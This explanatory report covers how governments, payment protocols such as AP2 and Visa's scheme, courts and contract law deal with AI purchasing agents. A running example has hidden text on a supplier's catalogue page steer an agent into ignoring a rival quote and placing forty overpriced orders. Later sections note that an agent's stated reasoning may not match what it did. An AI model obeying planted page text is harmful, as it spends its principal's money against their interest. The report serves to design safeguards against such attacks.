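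Human approval of a purchase can miss losses that occur after the order is placed. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which agents run an online business, includes suppliers that charge for the full quantity but ship only part of it. GPT-5.5 sent 17 orders to such suppliers in one simulated year. In the paper's example, it never compared the warehouse stock with its orders. A person approving those orders would have seen the right goods at an acceptable price. To catch the shortfall, someone has to count the goods when they arrive, preferably before the agent orders from the same supplier again.

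## What do governments already require of those who deploy agents?

Governments mostly don't require companies to test agents, limit their spending or approve their purchases. Singapore has published detailed guidance for deployers, but it is voluntary. The European Union has a binding AI law, but its strictest rules don't apply yet and will probably never cover an agent that only buys goods such as blades. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed compulsory evaluations for the most advanced models, but none of the proposals is law.

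### Singapore's advice to deployers

Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), first published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions.

| Dimension | What IMDA recommends | What the manufacturer might do |
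|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | Choose suitable tasks, and restrict the agent's tools, permissions and freedom to plan | Let the agent reorder blades but not sign maintenance contracts |
| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Divide responsibilities within the company and with its vendors, and require approval at important points | Name the person who answers for the agent's orders |
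| Implement technical controls and processes | Test the agent, introduce it gradually, monitor it and review changes | Replay old orders, and retest after a change of model |
| Enable end-user responsibility | Tell users what the agent can do, and train those who supervise it | Make sure staff can still buy blades if the agent fails |

IMDA asks deployers to consider how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Failures are worse when an action is hard to reverse, and IMDA's examples of such actions include entering into a contract or sale. Failures are more likely when the agent has more freedom, a more complex task or more contact with outside systems. An agent that reads suppliers' web pages is therefore riskier than one that reads only the company's own records, even if both place small orders.

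IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to instructions that the agent might ignore. If the manufacturer doesn't want its agent to use a tool, it should block the tool rather than tell the agent not to use it. Users also shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have, so a buyer who may spend $5,000 can't authorise an agent to spend $10,000. But the framework doesn't specify which quantities to cap, so a company could follow it and still have only the per-order limit that failed to stop the forty orders.

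IMDA's advice on approval is also flexible. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that might need a person's approval, along with high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour. It also describes arrangements where a person approves only payments above a set amount. If the approval system breaks down or nobody is available, the agent's default should be not to act.

IMDA also recommends checking the people who approve orders. If they rarely reject anything or answer very quickly, they may be approving without reading. But the rejection rate is hard to interpret when bad orders are rare. If one of the manufacturer's 480 orders a year is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of them, almost the same as a reviewer who approves everything. Planting a few bad orders would show whether reviewers catch them.

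IMDA wants companies to test the whole workflow before deployment, checking whether the agent completes the task, follows company policy, uses the right tools in the right order and handles errors. Companies should repeat the tests with varied data in realistic conditions, but the framework sets no minimum number of runs or passing score. A manufacturer could try twenty varied orders three times each and reasonably believe it had followed the advice. Even if all sixty runs succeeded, the agent could be failing on nearly 5% of orders, or more if the repeats weren't independent.

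Singapore's agencies have also worked with Google to test web-browsing agents on possible public-sector tasks. An agent helping people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. In another task, the agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when told to. These results matter for commerce because most agent orders go through ordinary web pages, but IMDA reports no failure rates that a buyer could compare with its own agent's.

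### A help desk and a payroll

IMDA's case studies show how companies turn such advice into limits. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. The company first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

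A blade order would probably fall into the first or second group, depending on how easily the manufacturer can return the goods. For the first group, a reviewer at Dayos examines a sample of the agent's actions and the reasoning recorded for each every two weeks. On that schedule, the manufacturer might have caught the rigged catalogue page after about twenty orders and $3,300 of overpayment. The reviewer might also have learned from the recorded reasoning that the agent thought the rival supplier was unavailable, which the ledger didn't show. But IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

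Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, according to the case study. The study gives no error rate for the automated tickets, so it is better evidence that the design is practical than that it is safe.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out which employee records the agent may use, which rates and expense limits apply, and the most it may transfer in total, which is base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs any the credential doesn't allow. The agent sees only reference codes, never salaries or bank details, so hidden text can't trick it into revealing them.

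A ceiling on the total works well for payroll because the company knows in advance whom it has to pay and roughly how much. It would have done less for the manufacturer. Forty fairly priced orders cost about $33,300 a month, so a 10% margin would put the ceiling at about $36,700. The agent would have reached that ceiling only after placing 36 overpriced orders and overpaying by $6,000. With a 20% margin, it would have placed all forty overpriced orders. The manufacturer would do better to put a maximum price for each type of blade in the credential, which could have blocked the first order.

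### What the EU's AI Act requires now

The EU's AI Act is binding but has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, and also counts as an AI system. The rules for both therefore apply.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out. Developers must document their models and give the companies that build on them the information they need. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk,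 and developers must consider use in agents when they manage the risks.

The model behind a purchasing agent may therefore have to undergo compulsory tests. But these tests check for very large-scale harm, as OpenAI's governance framework suggests, and do not necessarily show whether the model would pay duplicate bills or accept a fake supplier as real.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. An agent that deals only with other machines falls outside this rule, according to AAIF, a foundation that supports open standards for agents. The manufacturer's agent would have to identify itself as AI in an email to a salesperson but not when it sends an order to the supplier's computer. The notice might make the salesperson more careful, but it wouldn't reveal whether the agent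 had invented a rival quote.

The manufacturer itself has at least one duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, which the EU decided was too burdensome. A short course on prompt injection would help meet the new duty, and the manufacturer could offer it without testing the agent.

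### Is a purchasing agent high-risk?

The AI Act's most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or performs a safety function in, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because it is intended for use in a sensitive area. The law firm Arthur Cox lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the justice system.

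Ordering blades isn't in any of these areas. It isn't a safety function either, because the July amendments exclude systems that serve only purposes such as automation, efficiency or convenience. An ordinary purchasing agent is therefore almost certainly not high-risk, but small changes to its job could make it so.

| What the agent is for | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering blades | Almost certainly not | Buying supplies is not a listed use |
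| Selecting freelance machine operators | Probably | The employment area includes recruitment and selection |
| Checking whether private customers can afford to buy on credit | Probably | The essential services area includes assessments of creditworthiness |
| Any office task, with no clear exclusions | Probably, under draft guidelines | The provider's description leaves room for high-risk uses |

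The last row comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Classification depends on the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and advertising. If the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Ruling them out in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests the system can be used for them.

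This could have the odd result that two manufacturers buy the same blades, one with a specialised purchasing agent and the other with a general office agent, but only the general agent has to meet the high-risk rules. Its provider could avoid those rules by stating clearly in all its materials that the agent is not for uses such as hiring. If a deployer then changed the agent's purpose to include hiring, the provider's duties could fall on the deployer.

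The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

If a purchasing agent were classed as high-risk, Article 9 of the AI Act would require its provider to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. A suitable threshold might be fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 orders. But the provider would choose the figure, and the Act mainly covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider could comply without testing for overpayment.

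These rules also don't apply yet. The July amendments delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether replacing an agent's underlying model would count as such a change, although it can alter how the agent behaves.

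The Act classifies systems by purpose, not by how much money an agent controls, so an agent that can spend $10 million on blades gets the same classification as one that can spend $200. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, finds that other EU laws on digital services cover agents only in part. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, and its AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

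### Standards, bank guidance and bills in the United States

The US government has started with voluntary standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) describes a programme to support industry standards, open-source agent protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

The programme's first outputs were mostly requests for input. NIST asked for information on agent security and for comments on a paper about how agents identify themselves and prove their permissions. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST also planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors. The evaluation method that NIST proposed in August is voluntary too, although the manufacturer could make it binding on its provider by including it in their contract.

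Bank regulators have long issued guidance to banks on managing the risk that a mathematical model gives wrong answers, for example about who will repay a loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised this guidance in April together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of both.

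This guidance therefore doesn't help a bank that buys its own office supplies through an agent. It also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, so it wouldn't cover even an alarm for prices more than 10% above market. The guidance isn't enforceable in any case. But the exclusion doesn't free banks to use agents carelessly, because regulators' general expectations on risk management still apply, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. Those expectations cover a bank's own systems and don't require it to test an agent that a customer uses to pay suppliers.

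Congress has three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would demand:

- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
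- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would stop developers such as OpenAI from deciding alone whether an advanced model is safe enough to release. The SAFE AI Act would require evaluators inside the company, which Anthropic and OpenAI have so far accepted voluntarily.

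None of this would test the manufacturer's agent, because approval would apply only to the model. A regulator could reasonably approve a model that poses no threat to public safety but sometimes pays 20% too much for blades.

### General law in the UK and a map from Australia

UK regulators have relied largely on general law. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would apply its existing ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, including when the company uses software to deal with its customers. These rules give a shop a reason to test an agent that sells to families, but they do little for the manufacturer, because it isn't a consumer.

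The Australian government funded *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report by the nonprofit Gradient Institute on what deployers can control when agents deal with each other. How much they can control depends on who governs the agents. If the manufacturer uses one agent to choose blades and another to check the order, it can change or stop both. If its agent trades in a marketplace with agreed rules, the manufacturer relies partly on the marketplace and its other members to enforce those rules. A company has the least control over other agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

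The safeguards needed against the same supplier could therefore depend on where it trades. A marketplace could expel a supplier whose agent sends false quotes. On the open internet, the manufacturer could stop its own agent from buying from that supplier but couldn't remove the supplier's agent. The report imposes no duties and makes no policy recommendations. It covers only failures between two or more agents, so a catalogue page with hidden text would fall outside its analysis unless the supplier also used an agent.

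### Where nobody has to test the agent

Even in the EU, with its binding law, no one has to show that an ordinary purchasing agent buys well before it starts spending.

| Company | Main duties under the AI Act now | What it need not show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Document the model, and evaluate it if it poses systemic risk | That the model resists overpriced quotes and duplicate bills |
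| Provider of the agent | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | That the agent completes purchases correctly |
| Manufacturer, as deployer | Support its staff's understanding of AI | That spending limits, alarms or reviews work |

There is a reasonable case for leaving some of this gap open. The manufacturer is spending its own money, knows what blades cost and can take the agent's card away. If the law required every company to run thousands of tests before using an agent, many small ones would sensibly keep buying blades by hand.

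The case is weaker when other people bear the harm. A manufacturer saves money if its agent lies to a supplier, and may profit if its agent joins a cartel, so it has little reason to test for either. Consumers bear their own losses but can't run thousands of trial purchases before letting an agent book a holiday.

The incentive to test is also weaker when many companies use the same agent. If one rigged page misled 1,000 manufacturers, they could lose $6.7 million in total, or an average of $6,700 each. No single manufacturer would want to spend much more on testing than it stood to lose. The provider could spread the cost of general tests over all its customers, but unless its agent is high-risk, it doesn't have to run those tests or show customers the results.

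## How can others check what an agent was authorised to do?

When the manufacturer's agent pays for blades, the bank sees an amount, a payee and a valid payment token, and the supplier sees an order. Neither sees the manufacturer's instructions to the agent, so neither can tell whether the manufacturer asked for these blades, accepted this price or even knows about the purchase.

Card networks' rules assume either that the customer is taking part in the purchase or that the merchant already has permission to charge the card, as it does for a subscription renewal. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's purchase fits neither case. The customer is absent and may never have dealt with the merchant the agent picks.

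Fraud checks have a similar problem. 3-D Secure, the standard check on online card payments, can use up to 150 pieces of data about the customer's device and behaviour. An agent in a data centre doesn't type or scroll like a person, so it looks suspicious, and it can't receive the text-message code that would clear the payment. An exemption for corporate purchasing might help the manufacturer, but it wasn't designed for family shopping.

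### What Google's protocol records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives banks and merchants signed evidence of what the user allowed. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, which is continuing the work.

The original version had three mandates. The intent mandate set rules for the purchase, such as price limits, timing and the item's features (*Agents of Commerce*). The cart mandate recorded the sale, and the payment mandate recorded the user's authorisation to pay.

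The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate states conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, while a closed one covers a particular cart and price. The open Checkout Mandate therefore roughly corresponds to the old intent mandate, and the closed one to the cart mandate.

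The records rely on digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature, made with a secret key, lets others confirm who signed a document and that nobody has changed it since. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the same cart, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order without being detected.

| Record | Contents | Signed by, if the buyer is present | Signed by, if the buyer is absent | Checked by |
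|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | Goods, prices and total | Supplier | Supplier | Buyer, if present |
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable goods, quantities and suppliers | Not needed | Buyer, beforehand | Supplier |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on amount, payees, cards and dates | Not needed | Buyer, beforehand | Payment companies |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The cart and its fingerprint | Buyer | Agent | Supplier |
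| Closed Payment Mandate | Payee, amount, card and the cart's fingerprint | Buyer | Agent | Payment companies |
| Receipts | Whether the order and payment went through | Supplier and payment processor | Supplier and payment processor | Anyone who reviews a dispute |

The payment companies here are the credential provider (such as a digital wallet), which issues the payment token; the supplier's payment processor; and sometimes the card network. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must run the checks, even at a company that uses a language model for other work.

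### One purchase, with and without the buyer

Suppose the agent finds a set of blades for $833 while the buyer is at her desk. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how such a purchase would go:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the supplier signs it to show that it will fulfil the order.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to an approval screen, which must run on ordinary code.
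3. The buyer sees the blades, the price and the card, and approves them with her fingerprint. The screen then signs the mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier. The supplier checks that the mandate matches the latest cart and requests payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart. The processor and the supplier each return a signed receipt.

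If the supplier raised the price to $900 after the buyer approved, the cart's fingerprint would change and no longer match the mandate.

Now suppose the buyer is going on holiday and wants the agent to reorder when stock runs low. Before she leaves, she signs an open Checkout Mandate for one set of a listed blade from either of two suppliers, and an open Payment Mandate for up to $1,000. Both contain the agent's public key, so other agents can't use them. Both should also have an expiry date, and the designers recommend the shortest period that lets the agent finish. Their sample mandate, which has a $200 limit for a $199 pair of trainers, lasts an hour.

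When stock runs low, the agent finds the blades and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The supplier and the payment companies receive the open and closed mandates and check that the purchase meets the buyer's conditions. If the supplier can't tell, it can ask the buyer to approve the purchase directly.

The supplier sees only part of what the buyer signed. The agent can reveal that this supplier is on the approved list without naming the other approved supplier. The $1,000 limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, so the supplier shouldn't learn how much it could charge. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, and a supplier that processes its own payments could see the limit.

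### Who drafts, signs and checks the mandates

The agent drafts the mandates, so a mistake can enter before anyone signs. If hidden text has misled the agent into treating the rival supplier as unavailable, its draft may list only one supplier. The buyer would have to notice the missing name, and the approval experiments suggest that people often miss such things. Her signature would then make the agent's mistake look like her own decision.

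The buyer might not hold the signing key, because AP2 allows the agent's provider to show the approval screen and sign with its own key. The signature then proves that the provider vouched for the buyer's consent. If the buyer later blames the provider for a bad purchase, much of the evidence about what she approved will come from the provider itself.

The supplier checks the Checkout Mandate, but a dishonest supplier has little reason to reject a sale. Spending limits are safer in the Payment Mandate, because the credential provider checks them before it releases a token.

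AP2 also has a rule against agents using one open mandate for several overlapping purchases. The agent's own software has to enforce much of this rule, preferably through ordinary code that the language model can't override. Credential providers and networks may reject duplicates but don't have to. If they don't reject them, a manufacturer relying on the rule depends partly on how well the agent's provider built that software.

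The protocol defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50, and its example of a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A company that confused cents with dollars could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low, so the manufacturer should test the limits with small orders first.

In a dispute, the reviewer recalculates the fingerprints and checks that the cart, mandates and receipts belong together. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records, how others can obtain them or who should win the dispute.

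### Visa, Mastercard and the OpenAI and Stripe checkout

AP2 reveals little about who runs an agent, because its designers want to limit what agents can do without having to trust them. Visa starts with identity instead. In October 2025 it announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with the internet company Cloudflare to help shops tell approved agents from malicious bots.

According to FBT Gibbons, the agent presents a signature showing that the network has approved it, information linking it to a customer the shop may already know, and a signed fingerprint of the payment details. The protocol rejects spending beyond the customer's limits before the payment goes through. Visa's *Find and Buy with AI* explains that, in its Intelligent Commerce programme, Visa also receives information about purchases as they happen, which it can use to control payments and help manage disputes.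 In June 2026, Visa announced a registry of agents and a system for scoring them (Visa, 2026).

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, focuses on the payment token, which works only for one merchant and one cart total. The model never receives the card details. The next table compares the schemes, using FBT Gibbons' account for the last three.

| Scheme | Identity of the agent | Scope of permission | Evidence in a dispute |
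|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A key for the agent, with wider identity checks left to other protocols | Goods, suppliers, amounts, dates and repeat purchases | Signed cart, mandates and receipts |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature showing that the network approved the agent | The customer's spending limits and conditions | A signed record of the agent, customer and payment details |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A separate acceptance framework, outside the public processing rules | Special tokens for agents | Existing dispute rules, which don't mention agents |
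| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | The shop's connection to the agent's provider | One merchant and one cart total | The token's merchant and amount |

A token for a single cart suits a purchase the buyer has just approved, but it can't express a standing instruction such as "reorder when stock runs low", which AP2's open mandates can. The schemes partly complement each other, since a shop could use Visa's signature to recognise an agent and AP2's mandate to check what the agent may buy.

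Card networks can make such designs mandatory through their rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for automated buying and selling on 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's core rules that month required identity to be checked according to its Intelligent Commerce specifications and payment to be made with the token issued for the purpose. Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents, so a bank handling a disputed agent purchase had to apply the rules on stored cards and authentication.

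Public standards are further behind. NIST's paper on agent identity and authorisation, open for comments until 2 April 2026, was only a concept paper. It contains no requirements for a company to comply with, so the manufacturer would have to choose among the private schemes.

### What a signature can't prove

Wagman writes that a signature can prove what a user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. The agent that booked a family's flights for the wrong weekend could have had a valid mandate for every ticket.

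A bank that checked every signature would also find nothing wrong with the manufacturer's forty orders. The supplier would have signed each cart, the part number and supplier would match the mandate, and each $1,000 payment would be within the limit. The receipts would show that the supplier accepted each order and that the money arrived. None of these records would include the rival's quote or the hidden text that made the agent ignore that quote.

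AP2's designers acknowledge that a manipulated agent may choose badly, but say the mandate limits the damage. How much it does so depends on the limits the buyer sets. A reusable Payment Mandate can cap both total spending and the number of purchases. A $10,000 budget would have stopped the agent after ten orders, just as a spending limit between reviews would.

A price limit would again work better. The Checkout Mandate fixes the quantity, so a maximum total also limits the unit price. If the buyer set the maximum at about $917, 10% above the market price, the credential provider would refuse the first $1,000 order. But a supplier that learned the limit could charge $900 every time. Over forty orders, it would overcharge the buyer by about $2,700, and every record would still be valid.

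Wagman wants mandates to describe the user's goals in more detail, including priorities, acceptable trade-offs and when the agent must ask. She also wants checks on an agent to cover whether it used its authority as intended, as well as whose agent it is and what it may spend.

Such mandates would catch more mistakes, but ordinary code can't easily decide whether a supplier is "reliable" or a hotel is "close enough to the beach". AP2 requires companies to treat any condition they don't recognise as failed. If a buyer wrote many unusual conditions into a mandate, shops would therefore keep refusing the agent or asking for her approval. The industry would first have to agree on a common set of conditions and how to test each one.

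### What logs would add, and what they reveal

An investigator could use a log of the agent's work to explain a purchase that the signed records only confirm. For the forty orders, the log would need a copy of the catalogue page as the agent received it, because the supplier could remove the hidden text before anyone looked. It would also need the quotes the agent collected, the suppliers it rejected, and the model and instructions in use. The investigator could then find the hidden text and see when the rival disappeared from the comparison. The pages and recorded actions would be better evidence than the agent's explanation, which may not accurately describe how it made the decision.

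Suppliers could learn from the same log how much the manufacturer is willing to pay, what their rivals charge and when it is about to run out of blades. A family's log might include the children's ages, a medical need or the dates when the house will be empty. If the provider keeps logs for thousands of customers, it also becomes an attractive target for thieves.

AP2's privacy techniques could reduce this problem. The manufacturer could keep the log and attach only a fingerprint of it to each order. In a dispute, the manufacturer would show the relevant part of the log to a reviewer, who could check that nobody had changed that part since the purchase.

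If the fingerprint covered only a spending limit in whole dollars up to $10,000, a supplier could work out the limit by calculating all 10,000 possible fingerprints and finding the match. AP2 prevents this by adding random data before calculating the fingerprint.

This would protect the log from later changes but wouldn't prove that it was complete when the agent made it. If the provider's software never recorded the catalogue page, the fingerprint would still match the log, even though the crucial page was missing. A deployer can test for such gaps by planting a rigged page and checking whether it appears in the log.

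### May a shop insist on knowing that it is dealing with an agent?

Identity checks only work if the agent identifies itself, and it has a reason not to when the shop would turn it away. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to add a label to the assistant's web requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against accessing computers without authorisation, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply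 that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

Amazon won at first, when Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had continued to access those systems without Amazon's authorisation after Amazon told it to stop, and had sent private user data to its own servers. On this view, a customer's permission to use their account wasn't enough. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

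On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because the assistant "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

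The ruling concerns only a temporary order and the meaning of "access" in these computer laws, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. It doesn't give agents a general right to hide what they are, or require shops to serve them. The judges note in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

By 21 September, Amazon had blocked Meta's agent Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that conflicts with the facts about its own servers. Those facts could matter because the August ruling relied on evidence that the access came through customers' own computers. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's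 article, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does itself, since at some point the provider may become the one accessing the site.

Shops have a fair case for being allowed to refuse agents, because they have to deal with fraudulent bots and may not want to handle returns when an agent orders the wrong thing. But a large shop can use the same power to keep out agents that would compare its prices with a rival's. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help with fraud, though it would also make it easier for shops to exclude them for commercial reasons.

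Goldman also asks where the ruling leaves customers, since a shop might pursue them instead of the agent's provider if they are the ones accessing the site. The manufacturer could face the same problem if its agent ordered from a supplier whose terms banned automated buying. A signed mandate would then prove that the manufacturer had authorised the purchase, but not that the supplier had agreed to deal with the agent.

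## Is a contract made by an AI agent binding?

A contract made by an AI agent is usually binding. If the manufacturer's agent orders blades and the supplier accepts, the manufacturer owes the price even if nobody there knew about the order. The main exceptions are when the supplier caused a mistake or should have noticed it. The supplier may then be unable to enforce the contract.

### Why software isn't an agent in law

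In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, under the principal's control. A company can be an agent, but software can't, because it isn't a legal person, so it can't own money or be sued. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of US case law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way its user didn't foresee.

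The rules for human agents are still a useful comparison. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. It has apparent authority when the other side reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act. Suppose a manufacturer's buyer has a $1,000 limit and places a $1,200 order. She has no actual authority for that order. But if the manufacturer calls her its head of purchasing and has paid for similar orders before, the supplier can rely on her apparent authority, and the manufacturer has to pay.

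With software, a court can reach the same result more directly. The order came from the manufacturer's tool, so it counts as the manufacturer's own act, and the $1,000 limit is an internal instruction that the supplier never saw.

Courts generally judge an offer or acceptance by how it would look to a reasonable person receiving it. In Project Vend, Claudius, an agent running a snack shop, offered someone a job as its security officer. Anyone who knew the agent's role would have struggled to argue that Anthropic was offering the job. A supplier that receives "we accept your price" from a company's purchasing agent has a much stronger case that the company agreed, even if the agent was only comparing options.

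### What US law provides

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text from 1999 that nearly every state has enacted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review, but the term doesn't make the program an agent in law.

Under Ohio's version of Section 14, reproduced by the legal research site Trellis, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Section 14 leaves the content of the contract to ordinary law, so it doesn't settle whether an odd clause in the supplier's terms is binding.

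Section 9 covers attribution, or whose act something was. An electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, which anyone can prove by any means, including the security procedure used. A signed mandate would be good evidence. The drafters commented that someone who uses a tool is responsible for its results. They assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but expected courts to adapt if programs became autonomous.

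Section 10, which covers changes and errors in electronic messages, gives the manufacturer only limited help. An individual who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's electronic agent can sometimes cancel if the system gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This protects a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a supplier's automated order page, but not a company whose own software made the error.

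The manufacturer would have to turn to the general law of mistake, which section 10 preserves. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, one side can cancel a contract over its own serious mistake about a basic assumption if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. But it can't cancel if it bore the risk of the mistake. A supplier could argue that anyone who lets an AI agent order unsupervised, knowing that such agents make errors, has accepted that risk.

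### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published the text with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, so it fits language models better than older laws do.

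Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract only because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. If they haven't, those actions are attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. That person would normally be the manufacturer, not the provider whose servers run the agent.

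Under Article 8, the other side can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Suppose the manufacturer normally buys one set of blades at a time, and its agent orders 400 sets for about $333,000. The manufacturer could argue that it had no reason to expect this and that the supplier should have asked before shipping. If the agent ordered two sets instead of one, the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the manufacturer would have to pay for both. A payment cap can stop money leaving the account, but it doesn't change whether the manufacturer owes it.

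Article 8 is optional, so a country could enact the rest of the Model Law without it. The parties can also agree to exclude it, and a supplier might do so in its standard terms.

These rules have no legal force until a country enacts them, so the law governing a business's contract may not contain them. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, expected such legislation to take time because lawmakers have other priorities.

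### When programs trade at an absurd price

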